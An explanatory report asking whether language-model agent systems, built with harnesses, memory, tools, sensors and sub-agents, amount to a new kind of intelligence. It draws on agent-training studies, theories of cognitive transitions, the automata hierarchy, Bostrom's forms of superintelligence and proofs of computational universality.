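# Do memory, tools, sensors and multiple agents make language-model systems a new kind of intelligence?

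## From a language model to an agent system

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text, predicts which piece is likely to come next, adds that piece, and repeats. Most people first used one in a chat program like ChatGPT. Developers have since built software that calls a model repeatedly, lets it run programs and search the web, stores notes between calls, feeds it pictures or sensor readings, and runs many copies on one job. These additions raise scores on many tests. Researchers disagree about whether they also produce a new kind of intelligence or only make fuller use of the kind the model already had.

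The vocabulary is fairly settled. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook from Leiden University, defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effect and uses the feedback to adapt what it does next. A language-model agent consists of the model and the *harness*, which is all the code around the model. The harness writes the model's input, processes its output, runs the tools and keeps the records.

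### What a single call does

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights until the model's predictions fit the training data, and ordinary use afterwards does not change them. The model's input and output text is divided into *tokens*, each about as long as a short word or part of one. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains that each token is an integer pointing to an entry in the model's vocabulary. One call turns the input into tokens, runs them through the weights and produces output tokens one at a time. Every model has a *context window*, the maximum number of tokens one call can hold, including both input and output.

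A model can pick up new behaviour inside that window. If it sees a few invoices, each followed by the date in a company's odd format, it will usually write the next date in that format too. This is called *in-context learning*, and it doesn't change the model's weights. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) places it at one end of a range, with methods that exist only in the input and vanish with it. Permanent changes to the weights are at the other end.

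The model retains nothing from a call after it ends. A chat program seems to remember the conversation because the software resends the whole conversation with every new message. Codex works this way by design. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the last call carries 100,000 tokens, but the calls together carry about five million. OpenAI's servers reduce the computation by reusing earlier results for any opening stretch of input that has not changed since the previous call, but the history must still be supplied for the next call.

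### One bug, followed through the loop

ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How OpenAI Codex Works* uses the example of a programmer who types "fix the bug in the auth module". The auth module is the part of a program that handles log-ins.

The harness first builds the input. In Bolin's account, the input contains general instructions, descriptions of every available tool, rules about which folders the agent may change, any standing instructions from the user, a note of the current folder and, last, the programmer's sentence. It does not yet include any of the program's code.

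The model then produces either a message to the user or a request for a *tool*. Here it requests a command that prints a file. The model cannot open the file itself. It can only write the request in an agreed format. The harness runs the command, appends the result to the input, and calls the model again.

The cycle repeats until the model writes an ordinary message instead of another tool request, which ends the turn. In the newsletter's example, the agent reads several files, runs the existing tests to see which fail, edits the code, runs the tests again, fixes a fault that an automatic style checker found, and runs the tests once more. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. Each failed test informs the next edit, and all of the resulting improvement is in-context learning.

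On a long job the window fills up. Codex then *compacts* the conversation, replacing the full history with a much shorter list of items. Some harnesses also give the system *memory* by writing records that outlast the session to files outside the model's weights. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes a harness that Anthropic built for long coding jobs. An opening session prepares the workspace and a list of features. Each later session makes a small change, tests it, and leaves a progress record and a saved version of the code for the next session. For the log-in bug, the record might read "cause was a wrong time zone; two tests still fail". A new session with an empty window reads that line and continues the work.

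Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, find the word "memory" used for saved checkpoints, event logs, searchable stores, the current context and libraries of executable skills. To understand what a particular memory does, we need to know what it stores, what triggers a look-up, and whether the outcome changes later behaviour.

A second agent then checks the proposed fix. The harness opens a fresh context window, inserts the fix with an instruction to look for faults, and calls a model, often the same one. If the weights are the same, the reviewer differs from the first agent only in what its window contains. Its comments return as text, much as a test result does. A system can also use many more agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Moonshot, which says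 its Kimi K2.5 system can run up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. For the later K2.6, Moonshot gives 300 and 4,000. These figures don't show how much better the system works than a single agent.

So far, the system has handled only text. If the bug were a log-in button hidden behind a banner, the harness could take a screenshot, pass it to the model, carry out the mouse click the model specifies, and take another screenshot. A robot does the same with a camera and motors. This *sensing* lets the system observe the effects of its actions on the screen or in the physical world and use them to choose its next action.

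Arunkumar and colleagues write the whole cycle as a short set of equations:

- $O_t = \Phi(S_t)$: out of the full state of the world, the agent receives a partial observation.
- $M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1})$: the memory takes in the observation, the previous reasoning and the feedback from the last action.
- $Z_t \sim P_\theta(Z_t \mid M_t, O_t)$: the model produces reasoning or a plan.
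- $A_t \sim \pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t, M_t)$: the model produces an action.
- $S_{t+1} \leftarrow \mathrm{Env}(S_t, A_t)$: the world changes, and feedback $E_t$ comes back.

In the bug case, $S$ is the programmer's computer with all its files, $O$ is the file the agent is viewing, $M$ is the context window plus any notes, $A$ is the tool call and $E$ is the test output. The weights, $\theta$, have no time index because they stay fixed while the agent works. All changes during that time occur in $M$ or $S$.

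### Training moves into the loop

The agents of 2023 were mostly scripts around models that had not been trained to act as agents. ReAct, an early design, prompted a model to alternate written reasoning with actions, and Reflexion had it write a critique of its failed attempt before trying again. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) traces how developers then trained models to do what the scripts had done. The main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Developers trained planning into OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, then tool use into OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's K2. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) then presented the company's first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. Moonshot let the coordinating model of K2.5 create sub-agents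 during training, and it varied the harness while training the later Kimi K3. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) goes further and trains a model inside a finished commercial coding agent, with its compaction, session memory and sub-agents in place.

Training a model inside a harness makes it hard to separate the effects of scale from those of architecture. "Scale" means more weights, data and computation. "Architecture", in this debate, means the arrangement of parts around the model. With a 2023 model, one could compare its performance with and without a harness and attribute the difference to the harness. A model trained inside a harness doesn't provide a neutral baseline when run alone, because training has fitted its weights to tools that are now missing. That training is also computation, so some of the improvement from scale is skill at using the architecture.

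In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found functions on both sides of this line. They trained a model of nine billion weights to repair code, giving it written advice on repair strategies and a set of tools and automatic reminders, which a stronger model kept redesigning during training. They then tested what happened when each kind of help was removed. The benefit of the advice remained. A model trained with it averaged 38.3% on three benchmarks after it was withdrawn, while a model trained without advice, but with twice as many practice attempts, averaged 35.3%. Removing the tools and reminders lowered scores by up to 7.7 percentage points. Late in training, the model had begun to run fewer tests before submitting a fix, despite the reminders. A new submission tool solved this by running the tests automatically. More training might have built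 the same habit into the weights, and the same improvement would then have counted as the model's.

If the model and the harness contributed separately, their gains should add up. In *HarnessForge*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026) improved both together over three rounds, then tested every combination of old and new versions on a benchmark of tool use. The original pair solved 69.30% of the tasks and the final pair 77.19%. The final harness averaged 71.93% with earlier models, and the final model averaged 71.06% in earlier harnesses. The new harness alone therefore added roughly 2.6 points and the new model alone 1.8, which leaves about 3.5 of the 7.9 points attributable to how well the two work together. This estimate is rough because the averages mix several earlier versions. The total gain is also small, since the percentages fit a test of 114 tasks, which would make it nine tasks. Chen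 and colleagues used models of four and eight billion weights, and leave open whether the effect is as large in the biggest models.

The relative contributions of the harness and training also vary between studies. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, ran six versions of a small model in four harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Average success ranged from 2.14% in the worst harness to 9.27% in the best, but differed by less than one percentage point across the six versions of the model. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), however, reports that reinforcement learning with about 6,000 training examples raised another small model's success on the same benchmark from 41.8% to 56.4%. That model was trained in the harness it would later use. The first model was far weaker before training and learned from a fixed set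 of recorded attempts. Neither result alone shows how much the harness or training matters in general.

General training can also beat specialised training. The runs in *CoEvoBench* (2026) revised harnesses and trained a nine-billion-weight model to work with them. When the evaluators replaced the trained weights with the standard instruction-following version of that model, which had never been used with any of those harnesses, scores rose by a further 6.1 points in one comparison and 15.8 in another. This is some evidence that not every gain comes from a special fit between model and harness, though the model was small and the runs had trained it rather poorly.

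### Three answers

Some people think that combining a language model with memory, tools, sensors and other agents creates a new kind of intelligence, because each part can supply what another lacks and agents that exchange information may find what none would find alone. Others think these additions only bring out abilities the model already has, by letting it work longer, look things up and catch its own mistakes. A third view is that these systems still lack something essential, such as lasting learning in the weights or contact with the physical world, that more notes and tools can't replace.

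The first two answers are harder to tell apart than they sound. *HarnessX* (2026) argues that improving a small model's harness eventually reaches a ceiling, because no harness can supply reasoning ability that the model lacks. The deflationary answer predicts this. But the paper also argues that abilities trained into the model go unused if the harness never presents the information or tools that require them. Defenders of the deflationary answer can reply that these abilities were already in the weights, while defenders of the first answer can say that an ability no one could observe without the harness belongs to the model and harness together. Measuring the score again will not settle that dispute until the two sides agree on what would count as new.

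## What would count as a change in kind

Claims that AI has crossed a qualitative line are common. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) ranks the AI revolution with the origin of life and the origin of human language, because earlier information technology stored and moved information but left people to interpret it. More directly relevant to agent systems is *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, in which Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new social arrangement, not from better individual brains. They trace these leaps from primate groups through language to writing, law and bureaucracy. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. They expect the next leap to be a mixed society of people and agents, in which an agent can copy itself, give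 the copies parts of a task and recombine the results.

Evans and colleagues could be right, but the experiments they cite concern single models. In those experiments, a reasoning model generates a debate between several points of view, and amplifying the debate makes the model more accurate. Whether a society of agents would be a new kind of intelligence, or a large amount of the old kind, depends on what "kind" means. Biologists and philosophers have argued about a similar question for animal minds since the 1990s, and their definitions are a good place to start.

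### Transitions in how information flows

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight *major transitions* in the history of life, among them the move from single cells to multicellular bodies. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023), Barron, Halina and Klein apply the idea to nervous systems. They define a transition as a change in the structure of an animal's nervous system that alters how information flows through it, and therefore what the animal's descendants can evolve. The change may not give the animal any new ability at first.

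Barron and colleagues argue that defining transitions by abilities, such as language or imagination, leads to a dilemma. If the new ability helped the animals that first had it, ordinary natural selection explains it and no special category is needed. If it helped only their distant descendants, its appearance is unexplained, because natural selection can't favor a trait for benefits that come later. They suppose instead that each transition began by saving energy. A network that feeds its output back through the same neurons can do in several passes what a one-way network needs extra layers for. Needing fewer neurons matters because they use a lot of energy. The human brain is 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its energy. New abilities came later, in lineages that already had the more efficient design.

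They propose five types of nervous system:

- *Decentralised*, as in hydra and jellyfish. Nerve cells form a loose net without a brain, and local sensing drives local movement. Such animals can get used to a repeated stimulus or grow more sensitive to it.
- *Centralised*, as in flatworms and nematodes. The sense organs feed a brain, and commands flow out from it, mostly in one direction. The animal can combine several senses and coordinate a complicated body.
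- *Recurrent*, as in insects. Later stages feed back into earlier ones, so a signal can stay active after its cause has gone. This gives the insect a working memory, with which it can link events separated in time.
- *Laminated*, as in vertebrates and cephalopods. Several recurrent systems run side by side and influence one another. In mammals, loops through the basal ganglia pick out a goal while loops through the cerebellum refine the movement that achieves it.
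- *Reflective*, as in humans. The system can represent its own control flow (which operation happens when, and what triggers it) and rearrange it for the task. Language extends this to groups, since one person's instructions can redirect another person's thinking.

Barron and colleagues call their transitions "cumulative but not progressive". No stage is simply better than the one before. A nematode survives damage that would cripple a more complex animal, a central brain creates a bottleneck, and recurrent networks need more training before they are useful.

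Having a structure on this list isn't enough to establish that an agent system is a new kind of intelligence. We also need to know what the structure makes possible. The loop of tool calls and results looks like recurrence, a team of sub-agents looks like lamination, and an agent that edits its own harness fits the description of reflection. Barron and colleagues think their concept of architecture could apply to information-processing systems other than brains. But they also point out that any ordinary stored-program computer is capable of reflection, because a program can rewrite its own instructions.

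### Kinds of learning, and a complaint about the lists

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka divide the same history by what animals can learn. Their five transitions, in Barron and colleagues' summary, are learning that uses neurons at all, simple association, *unlimited associative learning*, imagination, and thought with symbols. In simple association, an animal might learn that a buzzer means food. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* defines the unlimited form as learning with practically no limit on the associations an animal can form or the actions a reward can reinforce. According to *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, an animal capable of this can perceive a stimulus made of several parts, complete a pattern from a part of it, and guess the right behaviour from past experience.

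Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, use unlimited associative learning to mark where conscious life began, so it isn't a ready-made test of intelligence. But the idea that learning can go from a closed list of cases to something open-ended still applies. An agent whose notes help only when the same bug comes back is limited to a closed list.

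*How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?* (Saberi, 2025) describes a long-running complaint that accounts of major transitions group together different kinds of change. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry used two criteria. Under the first, things that could once reproduce alone can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Under the second, information passes between generations in a new way. Multicellular bodies meet the first criterion, but human language meets only the second, and critics such as McShea and Simpson concluded that the list was a miscellaneous collection. Szathmáry replied that the two are linked in practice, because a new way of passing on information often had to come before a new kind of individual. Okasha and Herron were not persuaded and would keep only the first criterion. O'Malley and Powell would abandon a uniform definition.

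Saberi thinks this complaint applies to neither account of cognition, because each uses one definition throughout. But a list of transitions still depends on where it starts. In *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, Nejad Kourki (2025) argues that Barron and colleagues overlooked a "transition zero", when cells in a body began to coordinate before any of them were neurons.

The complaint matters for Evans and colleagues because their idea of a new social unit draws on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry. If a transition requires parts that can no longer reproduce alone, human society doesn't qualify, and neither does a society of agents if anyone can copy one agent and run it separately. Under the looser criterion about information, both might qualify. Two people using different criteria could therefore agree on every fact about a multi-agent system and still disagree about whether it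 is a transition.

### Machines ranked by the patterns they recognise

Klein and Barron look for a more exact criterion in *Comparing cognition across major transitions using the hierarchy of formal automata* (2024). They model a transition as a move on a scale, taken from theoretical computer science, that ranks idealised machines by the sets of strings they can recognise. A machine recognises a set if it can determine, for any string of letters, whether the string belongs to the set.

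The simplest machine on the scale has a narrow window that slides along the string, so it can enforce a rule such as "b never follows a". If it can also record that it has seen something, it can require a certain pair of letters to appear somewhere. Counting up to a limit and tracking order allow further rules. A *finite-state machine*, which has a fixed number of internal states, can check whether a pattern occurs an even number of times.

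A machine with a fixed number of states cannot check whether a string of any length consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. If it has 50 states, then after reading 51 different numbers of a's it must have been in the same state for at least two of them, and from then on it can't distinguish those two. Adding more states only moves the failure to longer strings. Adding a different kind of memory, a stack that grows with the input, solves the problem. Checking three matched runs (a's, then b's, then c's) requires a memory more flexible than a stack. The most powerful machine in this series is the Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape that it can read and rewrite, and there are proofs that a language model with a loop and unlimited external memory can match it.

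This is a very clear example of a change in kind, because no amount of the earlier resource is enough. It also suggests why memory might matter so much for agents. Barron and colleagues, following the computer scientist Richard Granger, attribute most of the gap between finite-state machines and Turing machines to memory and the control flow it allows.

But this result depends on strings having no maximum length. If no string is longer than 12 letters, a finite-state machine with enough states can handle every one of them, and a stack only lets a machine do the same job with fewer states. Real brains and computers always have such a limit on the strings they can handle. The hierarchy shows what a machine could do in principle, but not what a system of realistic size will learn to do.

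### An experiment with small networks

Voudouris, Barron and colleagues (2025) tested the five-transition account with artificial neural networks in *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition*. Three of the five researchers had proposed the account.

They wrote grammars at seven levels of the hierarchy. For each grammar, they generated 500 strings that obeyed the rules and 500 that broke them. Every string was 12 letters long and used a six-letter alphabet. The networks trained on 800 of these strings and then classified the other 200 (the methods section gives a 70/30 split instead).

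A *feed-forward* network took in the whole string at once and passed the information in one direction. A *recurrent* network read the string through a sliding window between one and 12 letters wide, and carried an internal state from each step to the next. Some recurrent networks were plain and others had gates, which control how much of the earlier state survives. The researchers also built *laminated* versions of each type by splitting the hidden layers into two channels that joined only at the end. Networks had between 32 and 512 neurons in up to three layers. A regression then estimated the percentage of test strings that each type would classify correctly with size and depth held equal:

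| What the rule concerns | Feed-forward | Plain recurrent | Gated recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which short sequences may appear | 96.5 | 95.5 | 97.8 |
| Which must appear | 91.2 | 88.1 | 93.2 |
| How often they appear, up to a limit | 92.5 | 89.2 | 93.7 |
| Their order | 92.7 | 90.3 | 93.4 |
| Repeats counted in cycles, such as even numbers | 86.8 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Matched halves (context-free) | 92.5 | 91.6 | 95.5 |
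| Matched thirds (context-sensitive) | 92.8 | 93.2 | 96.5 |

Gated recurrent networks beat feed-forward ones at every level, by 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points, with the three largest gains on the three hardest grammars. On matched thirds, the error rate fell from 7.2% to 3.5%. Plain recurrent networks did worse than feed-forward ones on five of the seven grammars, probably because they are unstable to train. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to the barrier that a lineage has to cross in a transition, where a better structure exists but is hard to benefit from. Lamination made almost no difference, changing the estimate by at most about half a point on any grammar, usually downwards.

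They conclude that recurrence widened what a network of a given size could learn, and they call the change qualitative. The convincing part is that a recurrent network accepts a wider range of inputs, since it can take a string whole or in pieces, while a feed-forward network must take it whole. The recurrent network's advantage disappeared when it received all 12 letters together.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. A network that could not handle matched thirds would not get 92.8% of them right. Because every string was 12 letters long, the networks could use shortcuts. In many matched-halves strings the linked letters are six places apart, so a seven-letter window contains both, and average accuracy was highest at that width. In matched thirds the distance is four, and the best width was five. The networks could therefore do well without the kind of memory that the hierarchy associates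 with these grammars. A better test would train networks on short strings and test them on longer ones, but Voudouris and colleagues did not set out to study that. Gated neurons also have extra weights for their gates, so networks with the same number of neurons did not have quite the same number of weights.

These results are weak evidence about agents, because the networks were tiny and their feedback ran inside the network, whereas an agent's loop runs outside the model. A language model also has a form of feedback even without a harness, since it takes its own output as input as it generates text. The lamination result is also weak evidence against teams of agents. The two channels in the experiment could not exchange anything until the last layer, while Barron and colleagues describe parallel systems that interact throughout, as do agents that send each other messages.

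A reasonable hypothesis from the experiment is that feedback should help most when a task arrives in pieces and the early pieces matter later. If a bug and all the relevant code fit in one context window, a loop that only re-reads them may add little. Feedback may help more if the code is too big for the window or if the agent has to run it to find out what is wrong.

### Speed, numbers and quality

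In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how a mind could greatly exceed ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists his three forms. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at work that splits into parallel parts. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, but it need not be faster or better at the tasks they can do.

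Only the last, quality superintelligence, is plainly a difference in kind, and it is the hardest to define. *Quality superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo, defines it as a system at least as fast as a human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", without explaining "qualitatively". Bostrom relies on an analogy with the gap between humans and other animals. Chimpanzees, for example, presumably could not prove a theorem, however many of them there were and however long they had.

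A claim that two systems differ in quality, and not only in speed, has no clear meaning until someone specifies what each system starts with and how much time and other resources it may use. Without those limits, a patient person with enough paper could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, including a superintelligence's, so every difference in quality would in principle be a difference in speed. The natural reply is that the person doesn't have the program, and finding it is the hard part. That seems correct, but it depends on specifying what the person starts with.

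The collective form raises a similar doubt. The reading group's notes suggest that a comparable fast mind could do anything a group can do at least as well, because it doesn't have to communicate with other members and can take on jobs that don't divide. The obvious exception is a group whose members know different things, though one fast mind could also try different approaches in turn. Copies of the same language model also share all their weights, so they begin with less variety than a human team.

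Bostrom also separates what a system can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by building other systems. He thinks his three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could in time build the other two. A test for a change in kind should therefore look at what an agent system can do directly. If a thousand fast agents design a better language model, the new model may be different in kind even though the agents were not.

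### Four tests

These accounts point to different kinds of evidence. The four tests below are this report's own working criteria, and no published account contains them as a set.

1. The budget test: the system solves problems that the model alone does not solve at any budget.
2. The learning test: the system keeps learning from experience, and what it learns transfers to tasks unlike those it has practised.
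3. The combination test: the parts together gain more than the sum of their separate gains.
4. The trend test: progress breaks from its earlier trend on a continuous measure.

The budget test comes from the automata hierarchy and from Bostrom's idea of quality. It requires more than an *equal-budget comparison*, in which the system and the model alone may use the same number of tokens. A system that scores higher at equal budgets is more efficient, but the model alone might match it with ten times as many tokens. Since nobody can try every budget, the practical evidence would be that the model's score levels off well below the system's as the model's budget grows.

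The budget test needs two conditions to be meaningful. First, it should count only the answer the model finally submits, because a model that samples its answers at random will eventually produce almost anything. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, 5,000 attempts give a 99% chance that at least one is right, but the model must still recognise the correct attempt. Second, the model alone should have the same facts in its context window that the full system can look up. A model can't work out last night's football score by thinking longer, but a search tool can find it, so adding search would pass the test as worded even though nobody would call the result a new kind of intelligence.

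The learning test combines Ginsburg and Jablonka's idea of open-ended learning with Barron and colleagues' idea that a transition matters for what it makes possible afterwards. One could apply it by running a system for a long time, then comparing it with an identical system whose memory is empty, on tasks that neither has seen. A lead that grows with experience and extends to unfamiliar tasks would be much stronger evidence of a change in kind than a lead only on repeats of old tasks, which would be recall.

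The combination test fits the claim that parts which supply each other's lacks form something new. Writing $G_A$ and $G_B$ for the gains from adding two parts separately, and $G_{AB}$ for the gain from adding both, it requires

$$G_{AB} > G_A + G_B.$$

A system can meet this condition simply because the success rates of its steps multiply. Suppose that a repair needs two steps, finding the fault and then fixing it, and that the model succeeds at each half the time. It completes 25% of repairs. A tool that raises the first step's success rate to 80% brings the total to 40%, and so does a tool that raises only the second. Each tool alone adds 15 points, but both together bring the total to 64%, a gain of 39 points rather than 30. Chen and colleagues' HarnessForge experiment, where the model and harness together gained more than the two did separately, might be an example. To meet the condition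 in a way that matters, a system has to do better than the rate found by multiplying the success rates of its steps.

The trend test should use a continuous measure, such as the length of task a system can complete, because pass-or-fail scores can jump while the underlying skill rises smoothly. This problem is central to the dispute over "emergent" abilities in language models. The trend test is also the test least closely tied to a change in kind. Barron and colleagues say explicitly that a transition need not be sudden. A real change in kind could spread through products and training methods too slowly to show up as a bend in any chart. A trend can also break without a change in kind. If new chips ran the same model 20 times faster, the number of tasks finished per day would rise far above its trend, but the system would have learned nothing new and could solve only the tasks it could already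 solve given more time.

A system can also pass the learning test and fail the budget test, or the reverse. Suppose a coding agent has spent a year on one company's software and kept good notes. It works faster every month, and its notes on how to track down faults help it on projects in languages it had not used before, so it passes the learning test. It fails the budget test if the model alone could still have solved each of those problems by using 50 times as many tokens. A model with a program that checks mathematical proofs could have the opposite result. It passes the budget test if the checker lets it find proofs that the model alone would never submit at any budget, because the model can't distinguish its good attempts from its bad ones. It fails the learning test if it then deletes everything and approaches the next theorem exactly as it approached the first.

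## What the feedback loop adds

Most current language models are *transformers*, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, using the output of the layer below. A model with 60 layers therefore has 60 stages of processing before it produces a token, whether the input is one line or a whole book. Some problems need more stages as they get longer, and feeding the model's output back in is one way to provide them.

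### Five people swapping rooms

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara, Dan and Eve are in rooms 1 to 5. Ann and Cara swap rooms, then Cara and Eve swap. Eve is now in room 1. If the same two swaps happen in the opposite order, Eve ends up in room 3. The order matters, so counting how often each person moved isn't enough. A light switch is easier to track because we only need to know whether the number of flips is odd or even, and different parts of a network can count different stretches of the list of flips at the same time.

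Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use a version with five numbered balls to explain what a single pass can't do. Earlier proofs show that in a single pass, transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve at any input length. If a widely believed but unproven conjecture (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹) is true, the swap problem lies outside that class, and no transformer that answers immediately can solve it for lists of every length. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that the swap problem has become a standard test because every other problem in the same family of state-tracking tasks can be converted into it.

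Despite this limit, a model with dozens of layers could, in principle, handle very long lists of swaps in one pass. It could merge neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) adapt a known construction of this kind in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*.

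Actual models do much worse than that. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, asked a model with 27 billion weights for the order of five items after two successive rearrangements. Without visible reasoning, it was right 3% of the time and usually copied the latest rearrangement. The theorem can't explain this failure, since two rearrangements need hardly any depth, and Lee warns against using it that way. Training hadn't produced the skill in a form that works in one pass. When the same model wrote out its steps, it was right 96% of the time.

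### Writing the steps down

Written steps help because each token becomes part of the input for the next pass. Once the model has written that Ann is in room 3 and Cara in room 1, the next pass only has to apply one more swap. Researchers call this written reasoning a *chain of thought*. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much it adds, depending on how the number of reasoning tokens grows with the length of the input, $n$:

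| Reasoning tokens | Rough number for $n$ = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | 10 | Slightly more at most, with no known practical example |
| Proportional to $n$ | 1,000 | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, including the swap problem |
| Polynomial in $n$ | 1,000,000 for $n^2$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

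The main step in the proof is to make the transformer imitate a Turing machine, writing one token for each step of the machine. If $t$ is the number of reasoning tokens and CoT($t$) the set of problems a transformer can solve with them, then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t + \log n).$$

Up to constant factors, $t$ tokens are enough for a transformer to do anything a Turing machine can do in $t$ steps, but not to solve a problem that needs much more than $t$ cells of memory. The construction relies on a simplified form of attention (how a transformer combines information from different tokens), a small change to the standard design, and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the input. But *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a similar result by Li and colleagues with fixed precision.

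Lee's larger test fits the theory fairly well. He gave ten models documents with 1,000 room swaps and told them not to use tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents, while four other models solved none. Sonnet used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, so its reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the input, at about 30 tokens per swap. One of the models that failed used up its allowance of 32,768 output tokens without reaching an answer.

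All of this happens inside a single call, without a harness. An experiment that compares an agent with "the model alone" therefore has to let the model write out its reasoning. Otherwise the agent gets credit for something the model can do by itself.

The harness becomes necessary when the reasoning no longer fits in the context window. Brösamle and Eckstein studied models that periodically write a summary and continue from the summary alone, much as Codex does when it compacts a conversation. They prove that the window then needs to be only as large as the memory the problem requires, however many steps the solution takes. A Sudoku solver, for example, may try millions of possibilities but only has to store the grid and its current guesses.

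Researchers trained small transformers to imitate a standard Sudoku-solving program. A six-layer model that kept all its reasoning in its context window did badly on long puzzles, even ones no longer than those in its training data, while a model of the same size that used summaries did well. A 12-layer model with summaries, trained only on puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which took between one million and nine million tokens.

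This result passes the budget test only if "the model alone" means a single call, because nine million tokens of search don't fit in a small window. If the bare model can also restart from its own summaries, the difference disappears. The summaries were also unusually good because the model was trained to record the solver's complete state, whereas a coding agent summarising a week of work can't predict which details it will need later.

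### A universal computer from an unmodified model

Summaries help the model use a limited context window. A harness can also give it memory outside the window. Schuurmans (2023) proved in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that such memory can, in principle, let a language model run any algorithm.

He starts from the limit on input length rather than fixed depth. A model that accepts at most 4,096 tokens has a finite, though enormous, number of possible inputs. If the model is also *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, then a finite table could replace it. Such a model is equivalent to a finite-state machine, which is near the bottom of the automata hierarchy.

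Schuurmans used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and made it deterministic by always taking its most probable token. He then connected it to a dictionary, a store that holds a value under each name. The entry called "op" contains the next prompt. The harness repeats this cycle:

1. It fetches the prompt under "op" and fills in any stored values that the prompt mentions.
2. It sends the prompt to the model.
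3. It finds any instructions in the output to change stored values, and changes them.
4. It stops if "op" now contains "halt", and otherwise starts again.

He restricted the harness to simple pattern matching, which a finite-state machine can do. If the harness had been more capable, a sceptic could have argued that it was the universal computer and the model was unnecessary.

The system then had to imitate a *universal* Turing machine, one that can run any program any computer can run. Schuurmans chose a very small one with 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. At each step the machine reads the symbol at its current position, writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and enters a new state. In its first state, for example, it rewrites the symbol it read and moves right, then enters the second state if the symbol was 0 or stays in the first state if it was 1.

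Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each state, with worked examples of the if-then rule to apply. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, so he had 29 distinct cases to test. The model's output was correct in all of them. Since the model is deterministic and the machine never produces any other case, the simulation stays correct for as long as it runs. It needs no change to the model's weights, but it does need unlimited memory. The method was also brittle, since several other models failed and he could not get reliable results from rules of the form "if, then, otherwise".

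Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, thought the pattern matching weakened this result because it did some of the model's work. Their version has no separate memory and uses the model's own text as a queue. The model reads two symbols at the front and adds its output at the end, then the reading position moves forward by one. They translated the same 15-state machine into 2,027 rules for this queue, put all the rules in a prompt, and checked that Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every one correctly. Software still has to hold the text and move the reading position, but it does nothing else.

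The text must be able to grow without limit. Only 16 of the 2,027 rules lengthen it, by adding two symbols instead of one. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a system whose text cannot grow is not universal. The construction is also extremely slow. By their step count, moving one cell to the right on a simulated tape of 100 cells usually takes about 980,000 calls to the model.

### Why universality is not intelligence

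If a language model in a loop can run any program, and if thinking is a kind of program, then the system may in principle be able to think any thought. But we can learn much less from this than it seems.

No real agent has the unlimited memory that universality requires, but neither does a laptop, and we still call laptops general-purpose computers. In practice, more storage extends what the system can do without any change to the model.

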